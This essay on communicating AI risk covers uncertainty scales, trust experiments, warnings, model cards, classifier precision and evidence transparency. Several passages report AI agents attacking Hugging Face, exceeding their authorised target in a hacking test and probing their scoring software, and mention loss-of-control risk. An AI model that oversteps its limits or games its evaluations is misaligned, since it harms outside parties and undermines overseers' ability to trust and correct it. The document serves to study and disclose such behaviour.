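| EFSA's term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
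| Almost impossible | 0–1% |

AI developers could use this scale to say how sure they are of a finding, but it is unsuitable for severe harms. Few people would accept a 3% chance of a fatal error just because it is labelled "extremely unlikely". The lowest band is even less helpful for catastrophes because it includes both 1 in 200, which a regulator might forbid, and 1 in a billion, which a regulator might ignore. A developer that calls a catastrophic risk "low" should give a narrower range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next year", and say whether the figure covers one user, one model or the whole industry.

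### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Communicators often leave out ranges because they fear losing readers' trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this fear is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate and a sentence saying that it was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then gave ratings on seven-point scales.

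| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations, a substantial effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary.) The range lowered trust in the number by only 0.17 standard deviations, which could be chance, and made no difference to trust in the writers. The vague sentence also lowered trust in the writers, by 0.28 standard deviations, but this effect did not appear in the second experiment. The evidence that vagueness reduces trust in the writers is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduces trust in the number.

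In a larger follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others a vague sentence like the one in the earlier study. The range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy at most, and did not affect how people saw its source. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, also found only a minimal effect, whether the figures described current deaths or predicted future ones. Across the two studies, the vague sentence could make both the number and its source seem less trustworthy.

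Kerr and colleagues cite a contrary study, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. They also point out that their own vague sentence didn't indicate how large the uncertainty was. Readers may have objected to this omission more than to the use of words. Milder hedges such as "around" and "estimated" did no harm in earlier experiments.

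Readers whose trust is unchanged may not have understood the range. If the range is 10% to 34%, the true figure could be twice the estimate, so readers have good reason to rely on the estimate less. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width made no clear difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Without context, they may not have known whether a gap of 142,000 unemployed people was large. A disclosure should therefore explain what a range means for the decision. If a chatbot's harmful error rate lies between 1% and 4%, and a hospital has decided that anything above 2% is too dangerous, the writer should say that the tests have not settled whether the chatbot is safe enough.

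These experiments used official statistics and health figures. A company describing its own product has a commercial interest in the result, so readers may be more suspicious of its ranges, or may give it credit for admitting a weakness. Until someone tests this, the evidence favours publishing a range over a number alone or a general admission of uncertainty.

### Give the same uncertainty to different audiences

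EFSA's 2019 guidance on communicating uncertainty describes three levels of communication. The entry level is for people without technical knowledge, the informed level for those with some knowledge of the subject, and the technical level for scientists. EFSA's communications staff write for the first two, and the scientists who did the assessment write for the third. All three versions have to agree on the conclusion and on how certain it is.

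Suppose that a developer asked a chatbot 400 questions about medicine doses and found 8 harmful errors. The versions might read:

- **Entry:** "Between 1 and 4 of every 100 answers about doses could be harmful. We can't be more exact because we tested only 400 questions."
- **Informed:** the same statement, followed by "Nurses wrote the questions. Patients may word theirs differently, and we have not tested how this affects the error rate."
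- **Technical:** "8 harmful errors in 400 (2.0%, 95% confidence interval 1.0–3.9%)", followed by how the developer chose the questions and who graded the answers.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. It accounts only for chance in which questions the developer picked, not for the difference between nurses and patients, so the informed version has to include that difference separately. If the difference could change a patient's decision, it belongs in the entry version too.

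EFSA based its guidance on published research, focus groups and a survey, and filled the gaps with reasoned judgement. Developers can use its structure with some confidence, but they should test the wording on their own readers.

### Should a disclosure describe success or failure?

On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra got 98% of single tries right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 91%. The models seem fairly close when compared by success rate, but the same results mean that Claude Opus 5.5 failed roughly four times as often, on about 9 tries in 100 compared with 2.

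This choice of frame can change serious decisions. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a risk of immediate death but offered better long-term survival. When the figures described how many patients lived, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same figures described how many died. The framing affected doctors as much as patients.

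*Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) recommends framing risks negatively for decision-makers, so that an executive reads that there is a 5% chance a safety claim is false rather than that the developer is 95% confident in it. This is clearly useful in a safety case, because the whole document argues that the system is safe and the executive may be eager to release it. A failure rate also makes it easier to calculate the number of errors. For example, a 2% failure rate on 50,000 answers a day means 1,000 errors a day.

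However, a negative frame also influences readers. In the lung cancer study, people who read about deaths were no better informed than those who read about survival, and more of them turned down the treatment with better long-term results. A disclosure meant to help readers make their own choice should not push them in either direction, so the FDA guide recommends giving both frames. This usually takes only a few more words: "Out of 100 answers, 98 were right and 2 were wrong."

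Disclosures should give both the success rate and the failure rate by default, with the failure rate first when an error could be severe or when the rest of the document argues for release. For a very small chance of catastrophe, the positive figure adds little, because "a 99.9% chance of no catastrophe" may sound reassuring even to someone who would find a risk of 1 in 1,000 unacceptable.

### When there is no usable frequency

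Some of the most serious AI risks have rarely or never occurred, so tests may be the only source of numbers on them. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

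A reader can't interpret a 0% failure rate without knowing how many cases were tested. If a model fails at rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the rule of thumb that after n cases without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. With 50 cases that is 6%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%.

Even a precise rate would apply only to the test. Most people do not give a model impossible hacking tasks, and some future user may give it a task that nobody thought to test. Kerr and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number itself (direct uncertainty) from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it (indirect uncertainty). A range can express direct uncertainty, but writers usually need words to explain indirect uncertainty.

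Writers can still publish a specialist's best judgement as a probability, as Fischhoff recommends, if they label it as a judgement. When specialists are unwilling to give even a rough range, a word like "unlikely" suggests an estimate that nobody has made. It is better to describe what the developer tested, how good the evidence is and what would change the conclusion. With an invented total of 300 cases, a statement about this risk might read:

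> We gave the model 300 hacking tasks that it could not complete within the rules. It never attacked a computer outside its assigned target. This test alone can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 1% on similar tasks. The result may not apply to work other than hacking, and we cannot estimate how often the model would break its limits in ordinary use. We think the evidence is good enough to release the model with monitoring. We would suspend access and reconsider if we confirmed even one attack on an outside computer.

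The last sentence tells outsiders which event to watch for, and they can later check whether the company did what it promised.

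## Writing for readers without technical training

The only safety information most chatbot users see is a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the box where they type. A writer who wants to tell them more can use a label, a card, a structured warning that describes particular risks with examples, or an interactive page. Researchers have tested all of these on people without technical training but have seldom compared them with each other.

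### A disclaimer compared with a structured warning

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual disclaimer with fuller warnings about using chatbots for health questions. It cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

The researchers randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group of 116 people saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window. The other four groups, 384 people in total, first read a series of on-screen cards. Each card named one risk, explained it briefly, showed an example conversation about health and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's answer.

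Two of these groups read about the general risks of chatbots and two about risks specific to health, although the general cards also used health examples. Within each pair, one group also read about how chatbots work, for example that they use probability to produce text and often can't trace where a statement came from. Everyone then went through the same five scripted conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and answered questions on five-point scales.

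| Average rating (1 to 5) | Disclaimer only | Structured warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to rely on them | 3.97 | 3.85 |

Reading the warnings lowered trust in chatbots by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Readers considered chatbots less competent and less honest, and were less willing to depend on them, share health information with them or follow their advice. The health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than the general ones. Explaining how chatbots work had no clear effect on trust (p = 0.07).

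Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the warnings would also make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but none of the four versions did. The small fall in confidence shown in the table could be due to chance.

The people who read the cards spent several minutes thinking about chatbot failures, while the others went straight to the conversations, so some of the difference may come from the extra attention rather than the wording. The experiment also had no group without a disclaimer, so it can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson as evidence that keeping a disclaimer on screen can reduce over-reliance, though such effects vary with the task and the user.

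### Different readers and different tasks

Before the experiment, participants answered two questions that tested their knowledge of AI. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, the people who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident that they could tell when to use one. The structured warnings lowered trust most among people with little knowledge, which brought their level of trust closer to that of better-informed participants. But only people who already understood chatbots became more confident in deciding when to rely on them.

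The warnings also affected people differently depending on their need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Those who enjoy it less became less sure of their own decisions after reading the cards.

These comparisons were exploratory. The evidence is fairly strong for the link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) but weaker for the other two results (p = 0.03 and 0.02). Zhou and colleagues reported ten such tests. If there were no real effects, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about 40% of the time.

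Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a traditional search engine for each kind of task. The table shows how much the warnings shifted their preference away from the chatbot.

| Task | Shift (standard deviations) | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing daily life with a condition such as arthritis | −0.30 | Yes |
| Answering medical questions | −0.29 | Yes |
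| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | Borderline |
| Healthy living | −0.11 | No |
| Companionship | −0.07 | No |

Companionship was the only task for which people preferred the chatbot to a search engine whichever warning they had seen. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a chatbot's company because it is immediate and doesn't judge them, and a warning about false facts doesn't change that. But a search engine is an odd alternative for someone who is lonely, and the result might have been different if the experiment had compared the chatbot with phoning a friend.

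### Why lower trust is not the same as better judgement

Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and the person acts on all of them. After reading a warning, they ignore 20. If they choose the 20 at random, they will on average ignore 2 wrong answers and 18 right ones. If they have learned which questions the chatbot handles badly, they might ignore 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones. Their trust could fall by the same amount in both cases, but their judgement has improved only in the second.

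Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so their results don't show whether lower trust made people's use of chatbots better or worse. It was probably a correction for people who knew little about chatbots and trusted them a great deal. It may have harmed people who already checked important answers and now avoid useful ones.

Confidence is also an imperfect measure, because people can be confident and wrong. The people who knew least started out the most confident, so making them less sure could be an improvement.

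In their written comments, many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. One decided that AI "can not be trusted" at all. The cards described what could go wrong and why, but gave readers no particular action to take. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond to the danger. They suggest that future warnings name other sources to check or say when to see a professional, though they have not tested this.

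The comments also show problems with using examples. A card about privacy made one reader think that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. Another thought the chatbot in the examples gave "substantially worse responses than any I have used", and a third attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. Examples should therefore come from the current version of the product readers use, or readers may decide that the warning doesn't apply to it.

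### A card compared with a full report

The standard model card is a poor template for a card aimed at lay readers. According to *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, the original format has nine sections, including metrics, evaluation data and quantitative analyses. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one interviewee called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but was not sure what the engineer's client would need. Developers also tend to leave out the section on bias, risks and limitations, which would help lay readers most. They had completed it in only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face, according to research that Zhou and colleagues cite.

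*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduces a card that describes one use of an AI system instead of the underlying model. The top gives the system's purpose and its risk level under the EU AI Act. The middle lists the system's benefits, its risks with the measures meant to reduce them, and the data it collects. The bottom explains how to report a problem and who is responsible for the system. A QR code links to the full report.

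The researchers tested the card on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each person read about two invented systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. They had the card for one system and a longer report covering the same topics for the other.

After reading each document, participants wrote an email. The developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation running it, to thank it or ask it to remove the system. Two researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. An email scored well if it was specific to the system, took a clear position and drew on a range of arguments.

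| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Time with report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability of report (0 to 100) | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability of card (0 to 100) | 67 | 69 | 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

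All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. Members of the public who had the card scored higher than developers and compliance experts who had the report. A short document written for lay readers can evidently help professionals too, at least when they have only a few minutes.

The quality scores probably make the card look more effective than it was. Both raters were on the team that designed it, and they rewarded emails that covered risks, data, benefits and safeguards, which are also the card's main sections, so a participant could score well by taking one point from each section. The scores also don't measure whether participants reached the right conclusion about the system, since either recommendation could earn full marks.

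Some participants thought the card gave too little detail. One developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and Bogucka and colleagues say that a card can't replace a full report when a company has to prove that it complies with the law. The card's text may also be too hard for some lay readers, since a readability formula rated an early version as suitable for people aged 16 to 17.

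A short model card can make people suspicious of both the card and the AI system. Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*, tested shorter and longer cards on non-experts. According to Bogucka and colleagues' summary, readers found the longer cards harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. It would be better to list on the card what it leaves out and where to find it than to add text to make the AI look more trustworthy.

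### What a label can do

A label has less room than a card, so the choice of facts matters more. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *When Life Gives You AI*, using an experiment based on the "market for lemons", economists' term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons").

The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether photographs showed skin cancer, whether to approve loan applications and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it over to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for a correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group.

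Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others had partial disclosure, which added an accuracy label. Every system with a low score was a lemon, but a third of the lemons had a high score because they did well on tests and badly in use. One group had full disclosure, which added a second label for the quality of the data behind each system and so revealed every lemon.

If λ is the share of lemons in the pool, the share of good systems among those with a high accuracy score is:

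(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − λ + λ/3)

The table shows what this means for someone choosing a system.

| Lemons in the pool of ten | Good systems among those with a high score | Chance of a right answer, choosing at random | Chance of a right answer, choosing a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 23% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. With six lemons in the pool, handing over a decision is therefore worthwhile only with the accuracy label. With nine lemons, it isn't worthwhile even with the label, because most of the high scores are misleading.

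The results broadly followed this pattern. People who saw the accuracy label did not hand over more decisions than people who saw only names, but they chose better systems when they handed one over. In each set of ten decisions, they got about 1.2 more right with three lemons in the pool, 0.8 more with six, and 0.3 more with nine, though the last gain could be chance.

The researchers tried full disclosure only in the pool with nine lemons, where it added about three right answers in every ten. Those participants could always identify a system that was right nine times out of ten, but they handed over only 58% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins each, or about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI whatever the labels showed.

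### Minimal or complete disclosure

Erlei and colleagues conclude that designers and regulators should prefer "strategically minimal disclosures" to exhaustive transparency. People made good use of a single score, but full information did not lead them to the best choices. The researchers also argue that exhaustive technical details can be hard for regulators to enforce or audit.

Their results support the narrower conclusion that a label can be short, but it has to contain the facts that would change the reader's choice, and one fact may not be enough. "Full disclosure" in this experiment meant two facts about each system, which is closer to a food label than to a 300-page system card. Where most systems were bad, the second fact was worth far more than the first, the accuracy score. The score hardly helped there because it didn't distinguish good systems from many of the bad ones.

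The experiment also tested labels under more favorable conditions than a real market would offer. Every score was true, and the researchers told participants how often a lemon would have a high score. A real company can choose which test result to publish, and a company whose product does well on tests but badly in use has the most to gain from advertising its score. This is a good reason for regulators to set a standard format, as Erlei and colleagues propose.

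The reasons for publishing a complete card are the same as those for publishing the minor risks of surgery. A few readers need the facts a short card would omit, specialists have to check them, and if the developer leaves them out, everyone else may wonder what it is hiding.

### Layered disclosure

Layered disclosure is meant to satisfy both sides by linking a short version to fuller ones. The QR code on Bogucka and colleagues' card is a simple example. *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety* (2025) considers the idea for AI in health care, where patients, clinicians and deployers need different information.

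*Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) presents a layered interactive page that shows 138 uses of facial recognition as dots on a map, from unlocking a phone to tracking people in public. A short guided story introduces the map before readers explore it themselves. Pointing at a dot brings up a picture, a brief description and the legal risk level of that use. Clicking it opens a longer profile with benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks.

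In a test with 140 Americans interested in technology, half used the Atlas and half used a dashboard modelled on an existing database of AI incidents. Of the Atlas users, 53% agreed that it helped them understand both the risks and the benefits of facial recognition, compared with 32% of the dashboard users. The Atlas was also rated higher for usability, at 68 out of 100 versus 50 for the dashboard. It was less helpful to people who already had strong opinions, and some participants wanted more detail about each use.

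This is modest evidence for layering. Besides being weaker in form, the dashboard did not give a balanced account of risks and benefits, so the test can't show how much the layers contributed. The researchers also treated the extra time people spent on the Atlas as engagement, whereas the later study of the card treated shorter times as efficiency. Either interpretation can be reasonable, but a developer should decide before testing a page whether its readers want to browse or to finish quickly.

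Neither study reports how many people went on from the short version to the longer one. Few readers probably will in ordinary use, so a writer should assume that most see only the short version. It must include any fact that could change many readers' decisions, even an embarrassing one. A developer that writes "tested for safety" in the short version and discloses a failed test only in the full report gives most readers a false impression.

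### Choosing a form

The best form depends on what the reader is doing when the information could help.

| Form | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | As a general reminder during use | Doesn't separate safe uses from risky ones |
| Structured warning | Before someone first uses AI for a serious purpose | Can lower trust without helping people decide when to rely on the system |
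| Label | When someone is choosing between systems | May omit the fact that matters most |
| Card | When someone is forming a view of one system | Can seem incomplete |
| Interactive page | When someone wants to explore many uses of a technology | Needs time and interest |

A developer can combine these forms. Someone choosing a health chatbot might compare labels, read one product's card, and later see a short notice next to a risky answer. Certification marks differ because their value depends on who awards them.

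### Rewriting a disclaimer

Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about medicines shows this line under every answer:

> AI can make mistakes. Check important information.

A parent who has asked how much of a medicine to give a child learns nothing about doses from this, and has to work out what to check and where. A better notice would name the task, the risk, the reason for it and what to do instead:

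> Check this dose before anyone takes it. Between 1 and 4 of every 100 answers this chatbot gives about doses could be harmful. It writes its answers itself and doesn't look doses up, so a wrong dose can sound as certain as a right one. Follow the label or leaflet that came with the medicine, or ask a pharmacist. **How we tested this**

The notice should appear next to an answer that contains a dose, not at the bottom of every page. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting information close to the point of decision. If the same words appeared under an answer about storing tablets, users would soon learn to ignore them.

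The risk figures come from the invented test in the previous section. A developer that has not run such a test should say, "We have not measured how often its doses are wrong."

The sentence giving the reason corrects the belief that the chatbot copies its answers from an official database, and explains why a confident tone does not show that an answer is correct. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants had not known "how convincingly it could be presented as facts". Since explaining how chatbots work had no clear effect in their experiment, this is the first sentence to cut if space is short.

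"Check important information" leaves the parent to find a reliable source. The notice instead names two, the label and the pharmacist. It puts the label first because the label is likely to be in the house at two in the morning, when the pharmacist may be unavailable.

The last line links to the next layer, which would explain who wrote the test questions and how far the result applies to parents.

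The developer still has to test the notice on parents, and will need other notices for other tasks. If someone asks about a child who has already swallowed too much medicine, the chatbot should show an emergency number first. Someone who talks to the chatbot every night because they are lonely has little use for a warning about doses, and the developer would have to find out what that person needs to know.

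## Reporting evidence to specialists

The link under the medicine notice leads to the evidence for its claim that 1 to 4 of every 100 answers about doses could be harmful. Few parents will follow the link, but a technical regulator or a safety researcher may, because they want to know whether the test supports the claim. They need far more detail than a notice can hold.

### What it takes to check a safety claim

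If the developer tells a regulator that the chatbot is safe enough to answer questions about doses, the regulator's technical staff need eight kinds of information to check that claim.

| Information | For the medicine chatbot | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | At most 4% of answers about doses could cause harm | No result could contradict a claim like "safe for health questions" |
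| System version | The model, its hidden instructions and its active safeguards | The results may describe a different product from the one on sale |
| Test set-up | Who wrote the questions, who graded the answers, and the model's settings | Nobody can repeat the test |
| Effort to draw out the behaviour | How many times, and in how many ways, testers sought a harmful answer | A clean result may only mean that nobody tried hard |
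| Sample size | 8 harmful errors in 400 answers | Readers can't tell how far chance affected the rate |
| Comparison points | Error rates for the previous version and for a web search | Readers can't tell whether 2% is good |
| Failed or omitted tests | A Spanish version of the test that the developer abandoned | The published tests may be the flattering ones |
| Step from result to conclusion | Why the developer thinks a 2% error rate is acceptable | Readers have to guess the reasoning |

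Elicitation, the effort to draw out a behaviour, matters most when a test finds nothing. A report that the model always refused means little unless it gives the number of attempts, as with any 0% failure rate.

Developers can report all their results accurately and still draw a conclusion that the results don't support. OpenAI concluded in 2024 that its model o1-preview couldn't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons. Luca Righetti argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the company's test results did not clearly establish this. A developer can make it easier to check whether its conclusion follows from its results by announcing before a test which result would change its mind.

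### Why a detection rate is not enough

A model card that OpenAI published in November 2026 shows how important it is to choose the right numbers. It describes a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Older tools recognise copies of known images, whereas a classifier can also find new ones. ROOST, which makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

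The most obvious number to ask for is the detection rate, the share of abusive images that a classifier finds. Suppose 1 in 10,000 images on a website is abusive, and a classifier detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other images. Out of a million images, 100 are abusive, and the classifier flags 90 of them along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its flags are correct (90 of roughly 1,090).

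Specialists call this last figure precision. If p is the share of images that are abusive, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

precision = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

The same classifier can have almost any precision, depending on how common abusive images are:

| Share of images that are abusive | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
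| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

A developer that tests its classifier on equal numbers of abusive and harmless images would find it almost perfectly precise. A website that relied on this figure could hire far too few reviewers, or ban users automatically even though more than nine in ten of the images flagged on its site were harmless. OpenAI's (2026) card has a section on how to understand precision in use, and ROOST praises it for explaining why precision can differ so much between a test set and real traffic.

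In the invented example, finding every abusive image would raise the classifier's precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 47%. Even at 8%, the classifier would be useful for deciding which images people should look at, because they would have to review about 1,100 images instead of a million.

OpenAI's results are harder to compare than they look. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct, but that could mean precision rose from 4% to 8% or from 40% to 77%.

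Three early partners also reported results. At the first, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags, which is a measure of precision. At the second, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban, but that figure also depends on the partner's rules for banning people. The third reported a 90% detection rate for cases involving drawings or animations.

An average detection rate can also hide large differences between groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. If one in ten test images were tagged as showing Black children and the classifier detected 88% of the rest, its overall rate would be about 85%, even though it would miss 387 of every 1,000 images in that group. How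 far these detection rates apply outside the test depends on how well the test images represent real ones.

The card also discloses that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. Website operators can use these facts to decide where they need other safeguards. Rodriguez and colleagues, one of whom works for ROOST, credit OpenAI for revealing the racial gap and expect it to investigate the cause. They note that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers publish no model cards. The first company to publish such results therefore attracts criticism that its more secretive competitors avoid.

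### The case for publishing the evidence

Some researchers think AI companies should publish much more of this kind of evidence about catastrophic risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues this about one such risk, that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models from outside the companies that build them.

After a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety. People in the industry began discussing how outsiders could verify promises to slow down, evaluate safety cases and audit companies' compliance with their own policies. Cotra supports this work but thinks focusing on verification is premature, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute. No company publicly addresses all the important questions about this risk.

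Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. An auditor could confirm that a score is correct and still not know whether the model is safe.

Cotra concludes that companies and outside investigators first have to produce much more evidence. Investigators should form hypotheses about the risk and look for ways to test them, as scientists do. They should then publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can, which Cotra calls evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

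Cotra expects three groups to benefit:

- **Competitors** could copy safety methods that work. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so their researchers study each other's system cards, which seldom contain enough detail to be as useful as they could be.
- **Outside scientists** could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than a company's employees from faster progress, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed.
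- **Anyone choosing or judging an evaluator** could see how well it had done its work. A company would find it harder to hire a lenient one.

The third point applies to the medicine chatbot too. If an outside tester reports only that the chatbot passed, readers can't tell whether the tester tried 400 difficult questions or 20 easy ones.

### What METR published and what OpenAI withheld

Cotra helped apply this principle in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the attack on Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of individual AI agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

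The public report explains where this evidence came from and what it might lack. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. As a result, METR substantially expanded and revised its report. To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

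METR also disclosed a serious weakness in its method. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model's analysis was deceptive, but could not rule it out.

The evidence was detailed enough to change how people understood the incident. METR concluded from the messages and reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their scoring software worked, whereas Mission Local had described the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the answers to a test.

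OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the investigation. METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning in its private report. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model, and some figures about the transcripts. METR did not publish its own prompts or code.

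The report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but the statement comes from someone who saw the original. Under California's law, by contrast, only the developer has to explain a redaction.

Under the agreed scope, METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would help. Anyone who cites the report as evidence that OpenAI has solved the problem is claiming more than it supports.

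Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as its writers. This seems right for the sequence of events, which METR documents at length. It is less convincing for the agents' motives, because readers can't check whether 30 passages are typical of 1,300 very long transcripts.

### The case for private audit

Alternatively, a developer could write a full safety case and let auditors examine it in confidence. The public would learn the auditors' conclusion and perhaps see a summary.

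The main advantage of reporting to specialist auditors is that they can see more than the public. OpenAI gave METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts that it would have been unlikely to post online. Some evidence is also dangerous to publish. A convincing test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might include instructions for making one, and a full account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get around it.

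Publicity can also discourage companies from cooperating. METR admitted that its investigators worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This worry affected their judgement when they drafted, edited and agreed redactions, though METR stands by its conclusions. A confidential report might have been blunter. But an auditor who depends on a company's goodwill has the same reason to be gentle in a confidential report, and outsiders can't check whether that happened.

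The structure of a safety case helps an auditor find the weakest step in the argument, whereas even a specialist might read a thousand published transcripts and still be unsure what the company thinks they prove.

Evidence can be both structured and published, so the disagreement is about who should see it. Financial auditors can work largely in private because they check accounts against detailed public rules. No equivalent rules exist for loss of control, so AI auditors rely heavily on their own judgement, which outsiders can't assess without seeing the evidence. Until such rules exist, developers should publish their claims, methods, results and known gaps by default. They can reserve confidential audit for details that would help an attacker or reveal a real trade secret, and ask the auditor to state publicly whether those details would change the conclusion.

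### Turning one record into two views

Published evidence is of little use to specialists if they have to collect it from dozens of places. Companies report test results in model cards, papers and blog posts, and testers publish their own on leaderboards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a website that brings these results together and shows what information is missing from them.

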